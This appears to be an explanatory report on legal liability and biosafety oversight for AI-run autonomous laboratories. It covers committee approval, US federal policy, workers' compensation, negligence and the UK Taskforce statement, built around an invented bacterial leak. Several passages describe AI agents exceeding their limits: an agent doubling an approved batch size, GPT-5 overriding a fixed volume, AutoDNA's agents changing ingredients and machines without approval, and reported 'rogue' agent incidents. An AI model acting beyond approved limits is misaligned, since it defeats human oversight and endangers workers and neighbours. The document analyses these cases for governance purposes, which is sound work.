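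The operator is the most likely to pay a fine. OSHA could cite it for failing to protect the technician, and the maximum fine for one serious violation is about 0.4% of the $4 million in losses. The maximum for a wilful violation is about 4%, but OSHA would need evidence that the operator knowingly ignored the rules or was indifferent to safety. The university could lose NIH funding if the Guidelines applied. Most moderate-risk bacteria are not select agents, but if this one were, the operator would have to report the release immediately and file a form within seven days, and it could be fined up to $870,549.

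None of these rules would require the agent developer, the model provider or the robot maker to report anything or pay a fine. OSHA couldn't penalise the operator for infecting the three people in the clinic, because they weren't the operator's employees. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive could prosecute the operator over both the technician and the neighbours, with no upper limit on the fine.

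## Committee approval when the machine chooses the experiment

An Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) does its main work before a biological project starts, when it decides whether the project may go ahead and on what conditions. Most American safety penalties, by contrast, follow an accident or an inspection. The committee's members approve an experiment based on a description of it. That suits a scientist who plans the work weeks ahead, but an agent may change the experiment many times in one night.

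### From registration to amendment

Suppose a university group wants to grow a genetically modified bacterium of moderate risk. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety* explains that, under the current NIH Guidelines, the group must register most work of this kind with its institution's committee and wait for approval.

The registration describes the organism, the modification and the planned procedures, and it must include a risk assessment. The principal investigator starts from the organism's risk group, a grade from 1 to 4 for how dangerous a microbe is to a healthy adult, and considers whether the modification makes the organism more or less dangerous. The assessment also covers handling, because needles, procedures that throw fine droplets into the air and large volumes of culture all add to the risk.

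The committee then makes its own assessment and chooses a biosafety level, which describes the precautions. This level often has the same number as the risk group, which describes the microbe. For example, a committee might keep work with a respiratory virus at level 2 and add breathing protection. The members also have to judge the facilities and the training of the staff. In a cloud laboratory, those facilities include a building that another company runs and robots the members have probably never seen.

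Approval comes with conditions, such as a containment level or a maximum batch size, and it expires. UNT Health, a university in Texas, asks investigators to renew a registration after three years and has a separate procedure for amendments before then. A change that could affect the risk has to go back to the committee before anyone makes it. Under the current Guidelines, a culture of modified organisms larger than 10 litres counts as large-scale work, which has its own containment rules. A committee can set a lower limit for a particular project, so an increase from 5 litres to 8 could breach the approval while staying under 10.

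### What the draft NIH policy would change

The policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 would sort research into three tiers.

| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the committee | New microbes with no risk group or recommended containment level; first requests to handle risk group 3 or 4 microbes at lower containment |
| The full committee | Unmodified microbes in risk groups 3 and 4; most genetically modified microbes above risk group 1 |
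| One member or a subgroup | Unmodified microbes in risk group 2; modified microbes in risk group 1; minor amendments to approved projects |

The last tier would be new, because the current Guidelines don't permit what NIH calls delegated review. The reviewer could pass a difficult case to the full committee and would have to tell the other members about every approval. One person could approve work with an unmodified bacterium of moderate risk, but work with a genetically modified version would generally go to the full committee.

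An agent could also move a project between tiers overnight by designing a novel organism. If the organism had no recommended containment level, a project that began with one member's signature would then need approval from NIH as well as the committee before the group could make the organism.

Approvals would last at most three years, after which the investigator would have to submit a new registration. Any change with a "potential impact on the original biosafety assessment" would need approval in advance. The draft doesn't define a minor amendment, so each institution would have to decide which of an agent's changes are minor enough for one committee member to approve.

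The institution would also need approval. An authorised official would sign a written assurance that the institution will follow the policy. The assurance would also set out who is responsible for what. NIH would approve it for up to four years and could restrict or withdraw that approval. Since no covered research may take place without an approved assurance, withdrawal could halt projects unrelated to the violation that prompted it.

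### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives an idea of how much an agent might change after a committee has voted. Its builders published their work in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user types a request, and AI agents search the literature, plan the experiment, write code for the machines and revise the plan based on the results. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

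*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the agents improved a method of making DNA with enzymes. The user asked for the highest possible yield and then the shortest possible time. The agents began by comparing two washing solutions. In later rounds they added a surfactant, a detergent-like chemical, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. The yield of each step rose from 93% to 98%. When they shortened the reaction, the yield fell slightly, and they stopped. The search took less than seven hours because AutoDNA could run similar experiments side by side.

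Nobody had given the agents a list of things to vary. They can also switch equipment. If a heater is busy, for instance, they rewrite the code to use another machine that can hold the same temperature.

A committee that had approved the first plan wouldn't have seen the surfactant, the higher concentrations or the substitute machine. That mattered little here, because the demonstrations used DNA and RNA, not living cells. With a pathogen, a more concentrated culture could make a spill worse, and a substitute machine might heat just as well but be worse at containing a leak.

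The publication started a dispute about oversight, which *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) quotes from *Nature*'s coverage. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist outside the team, objected that people set up the operation "and then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Chen's reply concedes much of Lucks's point, since the laboratory would still need these safeguards.

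James Zou, who wrote a commentary accompanying the paper, distinguished operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. In the earlier paper, an agent detected that its code had left out a transfer of liquid, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. But an experiment can run perfectly and still make something dangerous, so Zou wants laboratories to screen experiments before they begin.

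People did more in AutoDNA than Lucks's remark suggests. Turner points out that they prepared the reagents, replaced supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. But none of those jobs amounts to approving the plan, since a technician who refills a bottle may not know what the agent will do with it.

### Three ways to review self-directed work

A committee that approved every experiment would know exactly what it had approved, but the review could take too long. The protein project in Boston tested 29,527 of GPT-5's recipes. At five minutes each, a reviewer would have needed about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Reviewing whole rounds would have been realistic in that project, which had only six, but most committees could not have arranged a meeting before AutoDNA's search ended. Individual approval still makes sense for rare and dangerous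 steps, where a mistake would do much more harm than a few weeks' delay.

Alternatively, the committee can approve a range of experiments and let the agent choose among them. The approval might cover one strain, a list of ingredients, certain machines and a maximum volume, and software would reject everything else. NIH's draft doesn't mention ranges, but it seems to allow them. If the members have already assessed the most dangerous experiment in the range, switching to a less dangerous one shouldn't affect their assessment or require another vote.

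Finding the most dangerous experiment is difficult. If an agent can vary ten quantities, and the committee considers only the highest and lowest value of each, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. Limiting each quantity separately can also leave the one that matters uncontrolled. A cap on volume wouldn't stop an agent from doubling the number of bacteria in the vessel by growing a denser culture, so the committee might do better to cap the total number of bacteria.

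Approval is also difficult because AutoDNA's agents choose what to vary. A limit on five listed ingredients doesn't restrict a sixth that the agents might add. The safest rule is to forbid anything the committee hasn't listed, including substitute machines, but this gives up part of such a laboratory's appeal. Wu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agents can find factors experts might overlook.

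Limits on an experiment's inputs also do not control everything it produces. Bacteria can change as they grow, so a culture that stayed within every limit could still produce a strain that nobody had assessed. The software also has to contain the same limits as the approval, and in the invented laboratory it did not.

The remaining option is to require a person's authorisation at set points. R&D World's *The self driving lab a new roadmap for automation in synthetic biology* describes a framework with a human check at every transition between designing, building, testing and learning. The scientists behind the framework consider fully blind automation ethically unacceptable. But a laboratory like AutoDNA may go through all those stages several times in a night, so the robots would have to pause at each transition unless someone was on duty to approve the next stage.

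Such checks can become a formality. In the protein project, GPT-5 once specified a negative volume of water. Technicians noticed but ran the experiments anyway, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. This may have been a reasonable way to find out what would happen with harmless ingredients. If the experiment involved a pathogen, the person checking the plan would need the knowledge to recognise a bad one, the time to read it and the authority to refuse it.

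A combination of methods looks more practical than any one alone. The agent could work freely within a narrow range and stop for a person's permission before using a new strain or a larger vessel, or after an unexpected result. Under NIH's draft, a single committee member might be able to approve a small extension of the range. A quick procedure would help, because people bypass slow or missing ones. In Liu and colleagues' chemistry campaign, the researcher changed the record directly because the software offered no way to amend an approved plan. Zou's screening would have to come first, since reviewers can't tell what an experiment is for from a list of permitted volumes and temperatures.

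### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

A separate federal policy covers experiments that could make a microbe or toxin more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or vaccination, and changing which hosts it can infect.

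By contrast, the government may fund research that could lead to such an outcome, but only after an independent federal body has reviewed it to make sure it doesn't meet the full definition.

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether the proposed work fits either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must certify the application. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year.

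An investigator who plans to use an agent has to sign the attestation before anyone knows what the experiments will be. The policy helps somewhat, because an outcome has "the potential" to occur only if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Something technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The investigator can therefore base the attestation on the organism, the goal and the range the agent may explore. A narrow range makes it much easier to sign with confidence.

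The duty continues after the work begins. If it emerges that the research could lead to a dangerous outcome, the investigator should halt it, analyse the risks with the institution's review group and inform the funding agency. If the research may meet the full definition, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

Investigators and their institutions can lose their current federal funding for "failure to recognize and report" unexpected dangerous research, and can become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties are not automatic, according to CITI Program, an organisation that trains researchers in compliance. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as a violation by their employer.

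Some of this is not yet in effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept on hold the projects NIH had already flagged until NIH issued its own requirements. Those were due by 17 November, but none had been found by early December. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the penalties into their grants and contracts.

### Dangerous results that nobody has read

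The word "recognize" could cause trouble for an investigator who relies on an agent. Suppose an agent is trying to make a bacterium grow faster, and late on a Friday its measurements indicate that one culture has also become resistant to a standard treatment. The agent stores the result and starts the next experiment. The investigator doesn't read the log until Monday.

It isn't clear whether that investigator has broken the rule, because the policy doesn't specify whether the 24 hours begin when the laboratory produces the result or when the investigator understands it. If they begin with the result, the deadline passed on Saturday. If they begin with understanding, an investigator could delay the deadline by not looking, which the penalty for failing to recognise a result seems intended to prevent. The policy also requires continuous evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with leaving results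 unread for a weekend.

But the policy doesn't define what counts as a failure to recognise, or distinguish a careless investigator from one who checked the results and made an honest mistake. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Until the agencies publish guidance, we can only guess how they will apply the policy, but they would probably be more lenient towards someone whose software flagged suspicious results and paused the work than towards someone who had arranged no checks.

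Failing to read the agent's results could also create liability under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through false claims. The July policy requires funding recipients to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions, which is one of the things the government must prove under the Act. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An honest oversight wouldn't meet that standard, but an investigator who repeatedly certified compliance without reading the results would have a weaker defence.

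Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Scientists may therefore use software to design a new microbe without breaking this policy. The exemption ends when a proposal includes plans to make the microbe and the work would meet either definition.

An autonomous laboratory may try to make a microbe only minutes after its software agent designs it. The proposal might not mention the microbe, because the agent hadn't thought of it yet. That omission probably wouldn't protect the investigator, since the main definition also covers research that "achieves" a dangerous outcome. A laboratory that wanted to rely on the exemption would need a firm barrier between the software that designs organisms and the robots that could build them.

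### What approval does to blame

Committee approval gives an investigator some protection. It is evidence that qualified people examined the plan and found the risks acceptable, and NIH can't complain that the work was unapproved. But a court hearing a compensation claim wouldn't normally have to treat approval as proof of reasonable care. The committee could have been wrong, or the investigator could have carried out a good plan badly.

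The protection also covers only what the investigator told the committee. If the registration implied that a scientist would choose each batch size, but software chose them instead, the committee never assessed the real project. An investigator would be much better protected if the registration named the agent, listed what it could change and explained what would stop it from going further.

Committee members face less risk. NIH's draft applies its penalties to the institution and doesn't mention personal liability for members. An injured person could still try to sue members for negligence under state law. Participants in medical trials have occasionally sued members of the ethics committees that approved the research. The claimant would have to show that the member owed them a duty of care, and that a careful member would have refused the project or set a condition that prevented the harm.

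Such a claim would usually be hard to win, and often not worth bringing because the university has more money. Universities commonly pay their committee members' legal costs, and state law may protect employees of public universities. The federal Volunteer Protection Act may also protect unpaid outside members, though it generally covers only ordinary carelessness, not gross negligence. A member who voted on a project despite a financial interest in it would be harder to defend, and the draft forbids such votes.

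The draft would make the committee's conduct easier to examine by requiring institutions to publish its meeting minutes, using a template that NIH (2026) has released for comment, and keep them online for at least five years. After an accident, anyone could check whether the minutes record a question about how the software would enforce a limit.

### The unapproved batch

In the invented case, the committee had set a maximum batch size, so a larger batch needed its approval regardless of why the agent chose it. The current Guidelines would have required the full committee to vote on the change. The draft might have let one member approve it as a minor amendment, but a cautious reviewer would probably have referred it to the full committee because the draft lists large culture volumes as a factor that can raise the risk.

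Nobody asked for approval, because nobody knew about the change. The draft has no exception for that, so the larger batch would still be a violation.

How much blame the investigator deserves depends on what happened to the limit after the committee set it. If the investigator never passed it to the laboratory, the basic mistake was theirs. But if they passed it on in writing, received confirmation that the software would enforce it, and the operator then entered a higher limit, they have a good defense against personal criticism. NIH could still act against the university in either case.

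The committee's position is fairly strong, since it set a limit and the agent exceeded it. That position would be weaker if its members knew that an agent would choose the batch sizes and never asked how the agent would be kept within the limit. The agent developer and the model provider took no part in the approval, and the committee has no authority over them.

The July policy probably wouldn't apply to the batch size alone, because growing more of a bacterium doesn't make it more dangerous. It could apply if the agent had also changed the growing conditions and produced a strain that resisted treatment. The investigator might then have only 24 hours to report a result that the laboratory had produced overnight with no one watching.

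## Compensation claims by workers, neighbours and other businesses

Fines and lost grants don't compensate anyone who was harmed, so the technician, the three patients at the clinic and the customer with the spoiled samples in the invented accident would each have to claim compensation for their losses. The technician would probably get some money quickly, but not the full $0.6 million. The patients could claim all their losses, but they would usually have to prove that somebody was careless, which could take years.

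### The injured technician

Almost every American state requires employers to carry workers' compensation insurance. A technician who caught an infection at work could claim without proving that the operator was careless, and would normally qualify even if they had ignored an alarm. Showing that the infection came from work can be difficult. It would be easy with an unusual laboratory strain, but the insurer might dispute the claim if many people catch the same bacterium at home.

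The insurance pays for treatment, usually replaces about two-thirds of lost wages up to a weekly maximum, and pays an additional amount for permanent disability, but it pays nothing for pain. Suppose the technician's $0.6 million consists of $250,000 for treatment, $240,000 in lost earnings and $110,000 for pain and distress. Workers' compensation would pay the $250,000 for treatment and $160,000 of the lost earnings, leaving the technician $190,000 short, or more if the weekly maximum applied.

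The technician generally can't sue the operator for the rest. The main exception is for deliberate harm, and some states extend it to employers who knew an injury was substantially certain. Ordinary carelessness doesn't count, and in most states gross negligence doesn't either. An operator that entered the wrong batch limit in its software would therefore still be protected from a lawsuit by the technician.

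Outside companies have no such protection. The technician could sue the robot maker over the sensor, the agent developer over limits that were too wide, or the university if it never passed on the approved batch size. These claims require proof of carelessness or a defective product. If a claim succeeds, the compensation insurer can usually take back what it has paid, so the technician doesn't collect twice for the same loss.

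When a colleague in an ordinary laboratory chooses a dangerous batch size, the restriction on suing usually protects the colleague as well as the employer, but when an outside firm's agent chooses it in an autonomous laboratory, the injured technician can sue that firm. The firm may find this unfair, because in most states it can't make the employer contribute to the compensation unless the employer agreed to do so by contract. If the operator built its own agent, its staff would have no extra defendant to sue.

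English employees can sue their employers for negligence, and most employers must carry at least £5 million of insurance for such claims. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, if defective equipment injures an employee at work and the defect was somebody else's fault, such as the manufacturer's, the law treats the employer as negligent too. A technician in London could therefore sue the operator over the faulty sensor and leave the operator to pursue the robot maker. It is less clear whether a flaw in separately supplied software counts as a defect in equipment.

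### Students, visitors and service engineers

Workers' compensation covers employees, and many people in a research laboratory are not clearly employees. After Thea Ekins-Coward lost her arm, the University of Hawaii took the position both that she was an employee and that she was not. Courts look at who paid the person, who controlled the work and how the paperwork described the relationship, and states weigh these factors differently. A doctoral student paid a wage as a research assistant may be an employee while doing that job, but a student working on a thesis with a fellowship may not be.

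Students who aren't employees have no guaranteed payment, but they can sue the laboratory for their whole loss. They are better off than employees if the injury is serious and there is clear evidence of carelessness, but much worse off if the injury is moderate and there is no such evidence.

Visiting researchers may be able to claim workers' compensation from their home institution and also sue their host. But if the host directs their daily work, a court may treat them as borrowed employees, and the host may then have an employer's protection from such lawsuits.

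Service engineers have a clearer position. An engineer from the robot maker who catches the infection while repairing an arm can claim compensation through the robot maker and sue the operator for negligence. The two factory accidents described earlier suggest that such claims could become common.

### What the clinic's patients would have to prove

The patients have no link to the laboratory through an employer or a contract, so their main claim would probably be negligence. They would first have to show that the laboratory owed them a duty of care.

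A case about anthrax gives claimants some help. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after somebody sent anthrax through the post. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, which also runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), claiming that they had failed to keep the material secure. The defendants replied that they had no duty to protect him from a criminal. The federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether a laboratory that handles such materials owes the public reasonable care, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) the court ruled that it does. The judges reasoned that the defendants had "affirmatively chosen to work with an ultrahazardous substance". The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting liability.

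An accidental leak is a simpler case because no third party's crime is involved. But the Florida ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, and courts in other states don't have to follow it. It also concerned one of the most dangerous microbes known. Even so, a court would be unlikely to decide that an operator growing infectious bacteria owed no duty of care to the clinic next door.

The patients must then show that the defendant was careless. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

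B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the invented leak, with its $4 million of losses, had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. P × L is then $4,000 a year. Entering the committee's batch limit in the software would cost a few minutes of somebody's time, so leaving it out looks careless if the limit would have prevented the leak. Paying someone $200,000 a year to watch the robots overnight would pass the test only if the annual chance of a leak were above 5%. Courts use the formula as a guide and rarely have reliable numbers to put into it. For autonomous laboratories, nobody yet has a good estimate of P.

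It may be harder to show that a software company was careless. An essay in Noema magazine argues that AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that their safeguards were weak. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but American courts can decide that a whole industry has been careless. In a 1932 case, two tugs without working radios to receive the weather forecast lost their barges in a storm. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few other tugs had working radios. An agent developer without batch limits therefore couldn't defend itself solely by showing that its competitors had none either.

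The patients also have to show that the carelessness made them ill. A leak can have several legal causes. If the bacterium escaped only because the tube was open and the sensor missed it, both faults caused the leak. It is harder to show that the increase in batch size caused the illnesses. If a batch of the approved size would have infected the same three people, the increase made no difference, and a claim based on it alone would fail. If the larger batch infected one person who would otherwise have stayed well, only that patient could rely on the increase.

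### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement

Very few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and academics, published a legal statement on how existing English law applies to unintended harm from AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the group, and six barristers drafted the statement. It does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and probably to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

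The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". It notes that an AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant must find a responsible person or company. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between the businesses that supply and use AI, and negligence to be the main basis for claims by everyone else.

Its central sentence on autonomy is that a developer "and/or deployer" is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system could do and how closely people supervised it or should have. The law firm Pinsent Masons, which quotes the sentence in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, takes it to mean that a developer's risk of liability grows as its system needs less human input. That seems right, because a user is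 less likely to have made the mistake. But the sentence also covers deployers, including the operator of an autonomous laboratory.

The Taskforce expects a developer's legal risk to depend on what it sells. A firm that makes a tool for a narrow task is fairly likely to owe a duty of care to the people its mistakes could hurt. The company behind a general-purpose model is less exposed, because its model has so many uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. The small software firm in the invented case therefore faces a greater risk of liability than its model provider. But a provider that advertised its model for running laboratories would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

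The Taskforce suggests that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already sent out software updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that a developer might therefore think it safer to do nothing, but considers this danger small because failing to fix a known fault could itself be careless and would make an accident more likely.

#### Vicarious liability and duties that an employer cannot hand over

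Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Taskforce says this can't apply to an AI system, because a legal person must have committed the wrong. It can still apply when an employee uses the system carelessly, such as when an engineer types in the wrong limit.

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts could plausibly go further and extend an employer's liability for its employees to AI agents acting for a company. The patients would then ask whether a careful human technician would have doubled a batch without checking the approval. They wouldn't have to show what the operator should have done differently. This remains a proposal, and a court would have to decide what carelessness means for software.

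English law has another rule with a similar effect. Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes the duty remains liable even after giving the work to somebody else. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is one of them. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust itself would have to compensate the patient and then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

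The operator would be in the same position towards its technician. Even if it had chosen a respected agent developer and tested the software, it could still be liable for the developer's mistake. It is less clear whether the operator would be liable if the developer had also been careful. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the rule as making one party liable for another's negligence, so the technician might have nobody's negligence to rely on. The rule would not help the clinic's patients, because the operator had not taken on responsibility for their care.

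#### Causation when the records are missing

The Taskforce thinks the usual test of causation will often work for AI and describes several ways to handle cases where it doesn't.

A court may be generous to a claimant whose evidence is missing because of the defendant's failure. In a 2010 case, a ship's crewman with damaged hearing couldn't prove how noisy his workplace had been, because his employer had never measured the noise. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view such a claimant's evidence favourably and the employer's critically. Courts might treat an operator the same way if it failed to keep agent logs that it should have kept. Replay experiments like those described earlier could also fill gaps in the evidence.

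Another rule helps claimants when several careless parties contribute to one harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin cite the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each carelessly puts the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a dangerous level. Neither can avoid liability by pointing out that the other also polluted the river. Two leaks from the same laboratory building could raise the same problem.

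In rare cases, English courts have accepted proof that a defendant materially increased the risk of an injury, without proof that it caused the injury. They developed this exception for workers who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers, when science couldn't show whose dust had caused the cancer. The Taskforce thinks a court might take a similar approach to AI because it is opaque. That would be a large step, since a log is usually missing because of somebody's decision about storage rather than a limit of science.

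#### The critics

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft, argues that this uncertainty will stop people from claiming. A law firm takes a large financial risk on an injured person's case if it can't predict how the court will approach causation, so many victims may never find a lawyer. In March 2026, Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, made a similar point in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*, saying that it needed to be easier to prove what had caused the harm and who should pay.

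The association also feared a "justice gap". English law sometimes treats an unexpected event as breaking the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. If a court treated something an AI system had taught itself as such an event, the developer would escape liability and the claimant would have nobody else to sue. The final statement partly addresses this by comparing an AI system to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous is usually liable for what the child does with it, even if the child acts on purpose. But the exception for unforeseeable acts leaves a smaller gap.

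According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that courts may find it hard to make AI providers liable for the most autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. The Taskforce is most confident in existing law where people still supervise the system, so an autonomous laboratory running unsupervised at night is one of the harder cases. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out that the Taskforce's statement also leaves out questions about public authorities' use of AI. The statement therefore offers less guidance on government laboratories.

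### Could anyone have foreseen the agent's choice?

A company facing a claim over an agent's decision can easily argue that nobody could have predicted that decision. If courts accepted this argument, victims of the least predictable agents would have the weakest claims.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

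The main dispute is therefore likely to be whether the harm was foreseeable. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean report on New York Times coverage, says American lawyers expect foreseeability to be a central test in negligence cases about AI. A company that knew of a risk and did nothing would be easier to sue than one whose system did something its developers hadn't expected.

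Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because a burn from a lamp was an obvious danger, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. Similarly, an operator that grows infectious bacteria can foresee that a leak may infect people, even if it never imagined that an AI agent would raise the batch size overnight.

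Defendants can point to a 1964 English Court of Appeal decision that went the other way. Somebody at a factory had knocked a cement cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. The cover reacted chemically in a way that nobody then knew was possible, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The worker lost because the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which would have been foreseeable. The result might be similar if an agent found a new way to make a harmless microbe infectious, but probably not if it used too much of a known pathogen.

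The agent developer would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an excessive batch. It gave the agent a maximum batch size, presumably because it realised that an agent might ask for too much. The developer would do better to argue that it had reasonably relied on the operator to supply the right number.

Published accidents further weaken the defence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more cases of its agents misbehaving, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two as critical but took months to discover or disclose them. None of these cases involved laboratory work, so a defendant could argue that they are little guide to how an agent would handle bacteria. But GPT-5 had already overridden a fixed volume in the Boston protein project, and Smith and colleagues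 published that mistake in February 2026. Anyone who builds a laboratory agent after that date has reason to expect it to exceed a volume limit unless other software stops it.

The test is what a careful company would have known before the accident, so a developer sued over a 2024 leak could fairly object to evidence from 2026.

Lawyers disagree about how much difference this will make. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, thinks jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is the wrong rule, since some victims will have nobody careless to sue if even careful companies can't eliminate the risk that an agent will hurt outsiders. The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's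 AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue.

### Strict liability for dangerous work

Strict liability would avoid the dispute about carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* describes as unusual activities with a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Research is not exempt. In 1967, a California appeal court put the testing of a large rocket motor in the same category as blasting after vibrations from the test damaged a neighbour's well.

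Strict liability would still be hard to apply to most biological laboratories. In a leading 1990 case, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a manufacturer that had shipped a toxic, flammable chemical by rail, after thousands of gallons leaked from a tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful maintenance and handling can prevent such leaks, and the same is true of leaks of a moderate-risk bacterium. Evidence that a simple check would have stopped the bacterium from leaking would therefore strengthen the patients' negligence claim but weaken their case for strict liability. A laboratory working with a deadly, easily spread virus in a city would be a more plausible candidate, although even the Florida judges who called anthrax "ultrahazardous" were describing a duty of care.

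The use of an AI agent might strengthen the case for strict liability. If agents sometimes do dangerous things despite everyone's care, as Hawthorne suggests, the remaining risk is the kind that strict liability is meant to cover. Much would depend on how a court described the activity, because strict liability doesn't usually apply to common activities. The court could describe it as using an AI agent, which is common, or more narrowly as letting an agent grow pathogens overnight, which is uncommon.

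The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. A mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless but had to pay anyway. Later judges narrowed the rule. It now applies only if the defendant kept something exceptionally dangerous on the land, the use of the land was extraordinary for its time and place, and the kind of damage was foreseeable. In 1994, a water company lost its claim against a tannery whose solvent had polluted its supply, because nobody could have foreseen that damage when the spills happened. The judges did accept that the rule could cover storing large quantities of chemicals.

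Neither rule covers everyone who might suffer in the invented accident.

| Claimant | American rule on abnormally dangerous activities | *Rylands v Fletcher* |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Unlikely to help, because workers' compensation normally prevents a claim against the operator | No, because the rule doesn't cover bodily injury |
| Clinic patients | Yes, if the court decides that the work was abnormally dangerous | No, for the same reason |
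| Customer with spoiled samples | Doubtful, because the customer had put its samples there for its own benefit | No, because the bacterium reached the samples without leaving the operator's premises |

Because *Rylands* excludes bodily injury, it is little help after a leak of bacteria. The clinic's owner might use it to recover the cost of disinfecting the building, but the patients who caught the infection there would have to prove negligence. *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, quotes the Taskforce's description of most English cases where no one was at fault: "the risk of harm lies where it falls". In such a case, the patients would have to pay whatever part of the $3 million health services and insurance did not cover.

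### The customer with spoiled samples

The customer's main advantage is that its claim is for lost property. A business that lost only time or sales would face the rule on pure economic loss, under which the claims of the farmers with healthy animals failed.

If a customer's samples are contaminated in a shared laboratory, its contract with the operator probably limits what it can claim from the operator. It has no contract with the other research group, the agent developer or the robot maker, so it could try to sue them in negligence. It would have to show that they should have foreseen damage to other people's samples. Contamination is an obvious risk in a building where one track carries everyone's material between shared machines.

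The parties could argue more about the value of the samples than about who was to blame. A court can easily award the cost of replacing a standard cell line, but would find it much harder to value cells that a company has spent three years modifying, or the lead over competitors that it lost with them. A claimant can generally recover foreseeable losses that follow directly from the damage to its property, but not speculative profits.

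A court could also reduce the award if the customer's scientists had noticed signs of contamination in earlier results and let the laboratory continue. The Taskforce gives a user's failure to intervene "when errors first emerged" as an example. In England, such a failure can reduce damages but never removes them entirely. A few American states still reject a claim altogether if the claimant was even slightly careless.

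### Public universities and federal laboratories

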